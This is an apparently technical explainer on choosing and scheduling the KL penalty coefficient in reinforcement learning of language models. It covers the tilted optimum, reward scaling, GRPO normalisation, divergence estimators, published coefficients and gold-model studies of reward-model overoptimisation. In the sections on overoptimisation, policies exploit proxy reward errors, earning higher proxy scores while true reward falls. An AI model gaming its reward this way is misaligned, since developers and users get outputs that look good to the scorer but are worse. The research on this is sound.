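# Choosing and scheduling the KL coefficient that anchors a policy to its reference model

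## What the KL coefficient does

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the KL coefficient, β, is its weight in the training objective.

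Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. The policy is the model in training, seen as this distribution over responses, and the reference policy is the fixed model it is anchored to. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from example answers, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

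The reward used in training is usually a proxy for the true reward, which is what the developers want to raise, such as the usefulness of the answers. This proxy reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between responses to predict which one they would prefer. The proxy is reliable only on responses like those it learned from, so a policy that maximises it without restraint tends to end up producing responses that the proxy overrates. Lambert's examples of runs that went wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an extremely wrong answer.

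For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence can be estimated by sampling many responses from the policy, subtracting each response's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy, and averaging the differences. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical models are zero nats apart. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of scale. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under mild conditions that the resulting policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats from the reference, which is about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 3.6 for the best of 100.

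KL divergence is asymmetric because it averages over responses drawn from the policy. A policy that drops responses holding half of the reference's probability mass, and keeps the rest in proportion, diverges from the reference by only 0.7 nats. A policy that always gives a response the reference gives one time in a million diverges by 13.8 nats. Training code has to estimate this average from samples, and both the choice of estimator and the place where the penalty enters the computation affect how strongly a given β pulls the policy toward the reference.

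### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and E averages over the policy's own responses. If the policy is free to be any distribution at all, the maximum has a closed form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The reward-tilted reference, as Lambert calls it in *Lecture 10*, is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Only differences in reward matter. If one response scores d more than another, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β).

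The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and solving for the reward gives r = β(log π\* − log π_ref + log Z). Put that into the objective and the reference cancels, which leaves

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum. Any other policy falls below the maximum value by β times its divergence from π\*.

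Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential form to control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in 2010, and notes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. Notation still varies. Mroueh and several others write the penalty as KL divided by β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak anchor.

Because the optimum is a reweighting of the reference policy, it can be approximated without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference and weights each in proportion to the exponential of its scaled reward. The reweighted pool stands in for an ideally trained policy. It cannot represent a policy whose KL divergence from the uniformly weighted pool exceeds log 8,192, or about 9 nats, because at that point all the weight is on a single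 response.

### Two answers

Suppose a prompt has one good answer, with reward 1, and one bad answer, with reward 0, and the reference gives the good one with probability 0.1. At β = 1 the tilt multiplies the good answer's 0.1 by e, or 2.72, and leaves the bad answer's 0.9 alone. The weights are then 0.272 and 0.9, and the good answer's share of the total is 0.23. Repeating the sum for other coefficients gives:

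| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) | Probability of the good answer | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.109 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Because β sits inside an exponential, a tenfold cut from 10 to 1 moves the policy modestly, while another tenfold cut to 0.1 takes it nearly all the way to giving only correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, for any two-valued reward, the KL divergence rises towards −log of the reference's own success rate as β falls, but never reaches it. Here that limit is −log 0.1 = 2.303 nats. A policy at the limit would give only correct answers, in the reference's proportions, so lowering β further could not improve it.

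### A price and a quantity

Two numbers describe where a policy ends up. The KL budget K is the policy's divergence from its reference model, and the coefficient β is the penalty on that divergence, in reward per nat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes β as a coefficient that "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

The word "price" has an exact meaning along the curve of optimal policies, the curve that π\* traces as β falls. Write t for 1/β, the strength of the tilt. As t rises, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current π\*. The divergence rises at t times that variance, by a derivation in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026). Dividing one rate by the other, the variance cancels:

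(extra reward) / (extra KL) = 1/t = β.

At the optimum, a small increase in divergence raises expected reward by about β per nat, and this rate falls as the divergence grows. In the two-answer case, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the expected reward by about 0.0101 and the divergence by about 0.0205 nats, a ratio of 0.495. Over larger changes, the policy gains about 0.65 of reward per nat between β = 1 and β = 0.5, but only about 0.29 between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

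A developer can fix either β or the KL and let the other follow. The penalty form sets β. The budget form, with which Mroueh starts, maximises reward subject to a limit on the average KL. Its solution is the same tilted reference, with β now whatever value makes the policy use up the limit exactly. The two forms are therefore equivalent in theory, but the choice matters in practice because the same β has different effects in different settings. Dymetman calculates the β needed to bring the success rate to 90% when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It is about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.455 if it succeeds half the time. A reference that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no tilt. He concludes that a target success rate is easier to interpret than β, though using one requires first estimating how often the reference succeeds.

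When training methods are compared at the same β, one may drift further from the reference model than another, and its higher score may only reflect the larger KL divergence. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) therefore compares methods at a target KL of 0.1 and lets β adjust during training.

### When the reward follows a bell curve

One special case gives formulas simple enough to carry around. Suppose that the rewards of the reference's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the density exp(−(r−m)²/2σ²) by exp(r/β). Completing the square gives another normal distribution, of the same width, with its centre at m + σ²/β. Hence

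gain in expected reward = σ²/β.

For the divergence, start from a general identity that holds at the optimum: K equals the expected reward divided by β, minus log Z. A normal variable Y has log E[exp Y] equal to its mean plus half its variance, a step that *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) also relies on. Setting Y = r/β gives log Z = m/β + σ²/(2β²). The expected reward divided by β is m/β + σ²/β², and the difference between the two is

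K = σ²/(2β²).

Eliminating β from the two results leaves

gain = σ√(2K).

The reward gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. With σ = 1, a coefficient of 0.5 yields a gain of 2 for 2 nats, and a coefficient of 0.1 yields a gain of 10 for 50 nats. The KL penalty cancels exactly half of the gain σ²/β, so the objective improves by σ²/(2β). When many prompts share the same β, a prompt whose rewards have twice the standard deviation incurs four times as much KL.

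*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training, and speculated that this line might be an upper bound. Mroueh later proved a bound of this shape. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no policy at divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K), whatever algorithm produced it. Here σ is a parameter that describes the tails, and it can exceed the standard deviation. Heavier tails make the bound looser. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the bound to derive the same values as for a normally distributed reward. Maximising σ√(2K) − βK over K gives K = σ²/(2β²) and a net value of σ²/(2β), which is the most that the objective can improve for sub-Gaussian rewards.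 These results apply to the reward that training maximises. If that reward is a proxy, the true reward can level off or fall while the proxy keeps rising.

The formulas are still fairly accurate for non-normal rewards when the tilt is slight. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that for bounded rewards the gain is the variance divided by β, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/β as β grows. In the two-answer case the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so at β = 10 the formula predicts a gain of 0.0090, and the true gain is 0.0094. At β = 0.05 it predicts a gain of 1.8, but the reward cannot rise by more than 0.9. The formula overshoots because normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, while rewards in real tasks often have one.

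### Too large, too small, and out of reach

If β is too large, the policy barely moves from the reference and training achieves almost nothing. Setting it too low makes the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring responses, including those that score highest by mistake.

Small coefficients can also reduce the variety of correct answers, even when every score is correct, because a real network cannot represent every distribution. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy approaches the reference restricted to correct answers as β approaches zero, which preserves the reference's variety among them. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible three-token sequences, nine of them correct because the first and last tokens match, and a policy in which each token could depend only on the one before it. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β =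 0.1 it put 97% on a single one, whereas the ideal policy would have spread its probability over all nine. The same restricted network could represent policies much closer to that ideal, but they gave fewer correct answers, and at a small β the objective scores them lower. The toy case does not show how large the effect is in a language model, though the mechanism does not depend on the size.

A positive β, however small, keeps the policy from giving any response that the reference never gives. The formula multiplies the reference's probability by exp(r/β), which is finite, so a probability of zero stays zero. Giving such a response any probability would make the KL infinite, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes in its proof of the optimum that the objective is then minus infinity.

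Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the practical question is how much KL divergence it takes to make a given response likely. Suppose one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. If the reference produces that response one time in ten, a β of about 0.46 raises its probability to one half, with a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats. If the reference produces it one time in a million, reaching one half takes a β of about 0.07 and a divergence of 6.2 nats. The run must also sample the response before it can learn from its reward, and at the start a one-in-a-million response takes a million tries on average.

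## Why the same coefficient can mean different anchor strengths

At least three recipes since 2023 have set the KL coefficient to 0.04, but their anchors differ in strength. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a penalty weighed against scores from a reward model, while DeepSeekMath (2024) weighed its penalty against rewards rescaled within each group of responses to a prompt. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales rewards the same way as DeepSeekMath, but measures divergence from the policy that produced the latest samples instead of from a separate reference policy.

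β is measured in reward per nat of KL, so its value has a definite meaning only when a recipe also specifies the reward scale and how the code counts nats.

### The scale of the reward

If every reward is multiplied by a, the objective becomes a·E[r] − β·KL, which is maximized by the same policy as E[r] − (β/a)·KL. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) calls the ratio β/a the relative penalty. So β = 0.05 with a grader that awards 10 points for a correct answer acts like β = 0.005 with a grader that awards 1 point. In the two-answer case above, β = 0.5 raised the good answer's probability to 0.45. If that answer earned 5 instead of 1, the same β would act like 0.1 and raise the probability to 0.9996.

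Adding a constant to every reward does not change how strongly a given β anchors the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, shifts the reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) does the same, mainly to make runs easier to compare. Neither shift controls the spread of the scores, which does affect the anchor's strength. For normally distributed rewards, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the KL divergence at the same β.

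The best coefficient can also change when only the reward model changes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 with smaller reward models but found that 0.0325 worked better with 70-billion-parameter reward models.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, rescales rewards automatically. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The original version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

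Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts. The standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so after the division a correct and a wrong answer differ by 1/√(p(1−p)) instead of 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the policy that this objective favours. It is the familiar tilted reference, with β replaced by

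β · √(p(1−p)).

A nominal coefficient of 0.04 thus acts like 0.02 on prompts the policy solves half the time, 0.012 on those it solves one time in ten, and 0.004 on those it solves one time in a hundred. The formula is symmetric, so the anchor is equally weak on prompts the policy almost always solves.

The conversion also changes during training because p changes. Mroueh's formula gives the success rate after each round of GRPO from the rate before it, assuming every round reaches its optimum. In the two-answer case with β = 1, the good answer's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.76 in the first round, then falls back and settles at 0.45. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would settle at 0.23. The value of 0.45 matches the earlier result for β = 0.5 because the standard deviation is close to 0.5 at that probability.

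Some newer recipes don't divide by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the group's mean, and so does *Tutorial 402*, part of Thinking Machines' guide to its training library, on the grounds that dividing gives disproportionately large gradients to prompts whose rewards barely vary. Keeping β = 0.04 when switching from a recipe that divides to one that doesn't makes the anchor twice as strong on a prompt with a 50% success rate, and ten times as strong on one with a 1% success rate.

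When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the update. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies its penalty only to tokens with zero advantage. The penalty and the reward therefore never pull against each other on the same token, which makes the coefficient of 0.1 less restrictive than it looks.

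### Sums, averages and response length

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A recipe can subtract β times either that sum or the per-token average from the reward. If a 1,000-token response has drifted from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the sum is 10 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 using the sum but 0.0005 using the average, so the averaging recipe would need β = 50 to match. The conversion factor is the length of the response, so no single corrected β works for responses of different lengths.

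GRPO's objective also divides by response length. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s version, the average over tokens covers both the reward term and the KL penalty, so their ratio stays the same, though long responses lose weight relative to short ones. The ratio changes if the code averages only the penalty, or averages the two terms over different sets of tokens.

When the KL penalty is summed over tokens, longer responses incur larger penalties. With β = 0.05 and a drift of 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 0.1 for 200 tokens and 1 for 2,000 tokens, enough to cancel a reward of 1 for a correct answer. InstructGPT used β = 0.02 and capped responses at about 1,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports β = 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model that could write up to 32,768 tokens. That coefficient is twenty times smaller, but at the maximum lengths the same drift per token would produce a penalty 1.6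 times as large, before accounting for any difference in reward scale.

Length also makes the penalty act unevenly within a response. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the tokens that work out a solution from the decisions to stop or try again. If a response makes three attempts of 300 tokens each, the solutions contribute 900 terms to the penalty and the decisions contribute three. The penalty therefore restrains changes in how the model solves problems far more than changes in when it stops.

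### Three estimators of the divergence

Training code estimates the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Write ℓ for the log-ratio log π − log π_ref at one sampled token. Three estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post, are in common use:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that k1 and k3 equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, but k2 generally does not. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative on a single sample, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3.

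The KL estimate can be placed in the reward or in the loss. If it is in the reward, the code treats it as a constant and subtracts β times its value, so training makes heavily penalised tokens less likely. If it is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate while holding the samples fixed. The true gradient of the KL divergence contains both effects, because changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears.

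A choice between two tokens shows how much the placement matters. Suppose the policy gives token A probability 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5, so the divergence is 0.368 nats. The last two columns below show the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the policy's logit (raw score) for A. The correct value is 0.198. A positive value means that training lowers A's probability, back towards the reference.

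| Estimator | Value at A | Value at B | Average | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives the gradients that k1 and k3 produce when each is placed in the reward or in the loss, for whole responses sampled from the current policy. Only k1 in the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average.

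In the loss, k1 has no average effect at all. The reference is fixed, so differentiating k1 leaves only the gradient of log π. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is

Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount. A recipe that puts k1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty in expectation, whatever its β, though individual samples still add noise.

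Using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different quantity, the token-by-token forward KL divergence from the reference to the policy. In the example, this pulls the policy toward the reference twice as hard as it should. If the policy instead gives each token probability 0.5 and the reference gives A 0.9, the pull is about a quarter too weak, so no fixed factor converts a β for k3 in the loss into an equivalent β for the intended KL penalty.

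In the reward, k3 can push the policy the wrong way. It is largest for token B, which the policy produces too rarely, so training penalizes the policy for producing that token and drives it further from the reference. Shah and colleagues note that adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. In the table, the two gradients, −0.202 and 0.400, sum to the correct value of 0.198.

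*DeepSeek-V3.2* makes a similar correction with k3 in the loss alone. It multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Differentiating this ratio as well restores the missing part of the gradient. Another problem with plain k3 is that its gradient weights each token by π_ref/π, which has no upper limit. A token with probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy gets a weight of 100. The DeepSeek team links such large weights to noisy updates and unstable training.

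The square, k2, is the opposite of k3. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that it has the right gradient in the loss but the wrong value, so a team can train with it but should not report it as the KL divergence. That result concerns single tokens. In a long response, an early token also affects how far later tokens diverge. A penalty in the loss does not account for this effect, but k1 summed in the reward does.

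### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed wholly or partly at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, but at 0.05 it trained steadily and scored about the same as with no penalty, which is what we would expect if the penalty's gradient averages to zero.

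The other two combinations were stable, including k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the improvement was larger on mathematics, at 15.94%, than on the science questions, at 3.65%.

These comparisons hold β fixed and let the divergence vary, so the gap in scores could reflect a difference in anchor strength. In both stable combinations, a lower β gave higher scores, so whichever combination anchors more weakly would look better at the same β. The policies trained with k3 in the loss did stay closer to the reference by forward KL, but forward KL is the quantity that k3 in the loss reduces. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and concluded that neither measurement directly explains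 the gap. Comparing the combinations at equal divergence would help show whether anchor strength explains it.

The same two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, also worked when the samples came from an older version of the policy, as happens when generation and training run in parallel. With β = 0.005 on an arithmetic puzzle, each kept Qwen3-4B-Instruct stable, while training without a penalty was unstable. None of the four combinations has an exactly correct gradient in that setting.

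Researchers still use the same coefficient whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. *Echo Chamber* (2025) used 0.001 by default both for proximal policy optimization (PPO), with the penalty in the reward, and for GRPO, with k3 in the loss. The two algorithms did not necessarily have equally strong anchors.

### Divergence from which model

A penalty against the initial model limits the policy's total drift, while a penalty against the policy that produced the latest samples limits only each step, and many small steps can add up to a large drift. *Target Policy Optimization* used the second kind for small models trained from scratch, which had no separate reference model, to keep training stable while reusing each batch of samples for several updates.

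The difference can be calculated exactly if each round of training reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. One round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), before normalising. After m rounds the total multiplier is exp(m·r/β), the same as for a single round with coefficient β/m. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses β/m as the nominal scale for its repeated rounds. In the two-answer case with β = 1, the good answer's probability is 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two, 0.86 after four and 0.9996 after ten. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 0.23 however long training continued.

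In practice, updates stop well short of each round's optimum, so the policy drifts more slowly than β/m implies. But the penalty doesn't pull it back toward its starting point.

### Published coefficients

Many recent runs use no KL penalty, including the five in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Others keep one. For example, the run in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on Hebrew language models, uses a coefficient of 0.01. The table compares recent coefficients with older ones. A placement marked "usual" is the convention for the algorithm.

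| Recipe | β | Reward scale | Where the penalty enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022, history) | 0.02 | Reward-model score, demonstrations average 0 | Reward, k1 |
| DeepSeekMath (2024, history) | 0.04 | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Loss, k3 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024, history) | 0.05, or 0.0325 with 70B reward models | Reward-model score | Reward (usual for PPO) |
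| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32B run (2025) | 0.001 | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Loss, k3; new reference every 400 steps |
| *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) | 0.01 | Relative to the group | Loss (usual for GRPO), k3 |
| *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) | 0.1 | Irrelevant where the penalty acts | Loss, k2, only on tokens with zero advantage |
| Thinking Machines, suggested start | 0.05 | Group mean subtracted, no division | Advantage, token by token |

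The coefficients span a factor of 100, but a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a stronger anchor. DeepSeekMath and the DeepSeek-R1 run are the most comparable, since both divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards and put the k3 KL estimator in the loss. The R1 run's coefficient is 40 times smaller, and it loosened the anchor further by replacing the reference every 400 steps.

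A published value is better used as the centre of a search than copied directly. In InstructGPT's search, values from 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and 0 and 2 both did badly, on that reward model's scale. *Tulu 3* (2024), which trained on tasks with checkable answers, tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for each task.

### Reporting the divergence

Arithmetic can correct for a different reward scale, and roughly for length, but not for the estimator, whose effect depends on the current policy, or for how far training has progressed. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, β = 0.02 puts the optimum 1,250 nats from the reference. A run that stops after a fixed number of responses, 256,000 in InstructGPT's case, very probably stops before reaching that optimum, at a distance from the reference that depends on the learning rate as well as on β.

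Recipes should therefore report the divergence they reached as well as the coefficient, so that a team copying one can adjust β until its own divergence matches. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* did roughly this, choosing a coefficient (0.02 for most runs) that gave a KL in a range it considered reasonable. *Tulu 3* plots the divergence next to reward and response length. The divergence is informative even without a penalty. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) disables the penalty and reports that the divergence from the reference stayed below 0.3 over 150 training steps.

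To interpret a reported divergence, readers need to know the reference model, the prompts, the estimator, and whether the figure is per token or per response. For a 500-token response, 0.3 nats per response is a very small change, while 0.3 nats per token adds up to 150 nats.

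## How true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference

A reported KL divergence becomes useful once someone has measured true reward at that divergence. Human ratings cost too much to collect at every checkpoint of every run, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern that later studies follow.

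### The gold-model experiment

The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the reference's scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

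Write d for √K, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its reference. The gold reward R closely followed two simple laws:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. The first term is the gain that would continue if the proxy stayed as accurate as it was near the start, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller b. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for proxies of every size.

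Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning law after seeing all the data, so they could not test it the same way. That law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small divergences, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

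Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, ranked by a small proxy, was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which brought the gold score back up to 0.55.

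Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the rise of gold reward but could not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

The rise and fall in true reward has also appeared in other model families. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 15 epochs of PPO.

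A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. With only two policy sizes compared, this is weak evidence that a team could find a KL budget with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one trained against the same proxy.

### Where the peak lies

To find the peak of each law, set its derivative with respect to d to zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the derivative is a − 2b·d and the peak is at

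d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b).

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1).

As an example with invented constants, suppose best-of-n has a = 0.8 and b = 0.16, and reinforcement learning has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The best-of-n gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at 1.48 when d = exp(2) = 7.39, or 54.6 nats.

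The exponential makes the second peak hard to locate. Raising b by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.22, would move the peak from 54.6 nats to 31.6.

Missing the best d by a moderate amount loses little of the peak gain. A run that ends at m times the best d keeps a fraction m(1 − log m) of that gain under the reinforcement learning law and m(2 − m) under the best-of-n law. Neither fraction depends on a or b.

| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
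|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Under both laws, overshooting by a given factor costs more than undershooting by the same factor.

The peak also moves if the team replaces the proxy with a newly trained reward model. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the law gains a term, b·d·log k. The peak is then k times as high and k times as far out in d, or k² times as far in KL. They did not test this prediction, and it must break down for large k because the law fails at short distances.

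### From a peak to a coefficient

A KL budget converts to a coefficient if we know how fast the proxy reward rises. Suppose that it grows as c√K. Training with a penalty then maximises c√K − βK, and setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

β = c/(2√K).

For a normally distributed reward, c is σ√2, and the earlier formula K = σ²/(2β²) rearranges to β = c/(2√K). In the invented example, c is 0.7 and the peak is at 54.6 nats, so the coefficient that stops the policy at the peak is 0.7/(2 × 7.39), or about 0.047.

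As before, halving β quadruples the KL. By the table above, a coefficient twice the best value would lose 15% of the possible gain, while a coefficient half the best value would lose 39%. A team unsure between two values should therefore lean towards the larger one.

This conversion gives a starting point for a search. It assumes that the run continues until the penalty balances the reward, and many runs end before that. The team has to estimate the slope c from its own training curve, in the units its optimiser uses, whereas Gao and colleagues rescaled all scores after their experiments. They also found that proxy reward was only roughly linear in √K, and they could not fit it as well as gold reward. To locate the peak, the team also has to measure true reward at several distances from the reference.

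### Why reinforcement learning spends more divergence

The earlier formula for the KL of best-of-n sampling follows from a short calculation. Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward among everything the reference might write, as a fraction from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For a single draw from the reference, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density under best-of-n:

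KL = log n + (n−1)·E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n.

The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and shows that the true divergence can level off while the formula's value keeps growing. In the earlier two-answer case, where the reference gives the good answer 10% of the time, the best-of-100 policy is 2.3 nats from the reference, while the formula gives 3.6.

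Best-of-n sampling cannot get far from the reference policy, because reaching a KL divergence of 50 nats would take about 10²² samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning routinely goes that far. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), most PPO runs stayed under 150 nats, but some went beyond. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward and before it began to overoptimise.

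This happens because the two methods move away from the reference differently. Best-of-n only samples responses from the reference and picks the one the proxy ranks highest. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement changes the policy's word preferences without changing the reward, but it still counts fully towards the KL.

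The extra divergence comes from the training process, not from the KL-penalised objective. At any given KL, no policy earns a higher proxy reward than the reward-tilted reference. Mroueh compares the two methods by setting n = exp(K). Best-of-n then uses less than K nats, by the formula above, so an ideal policy with a budget of K nats scores at least as well on the proxy.

A KL budget measured with best-of-n does not carry over to PPO, or the reverse. Six nats might be near the peak in true reward for best-of-n but still early in optimization for PPO. The proxy score transfers somewhat better. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a higher gold reward. A best-of-n sweep, which needs no training, can give a rough idea of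 the proxy score at which to suspect overoptimization.

### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In one experiment, they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted gold reward against KL. The curves overlapped, but a larger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL. Stopping an unpenalised run at the right time could therefore give the same gold reward at the same KL as any penalised run.

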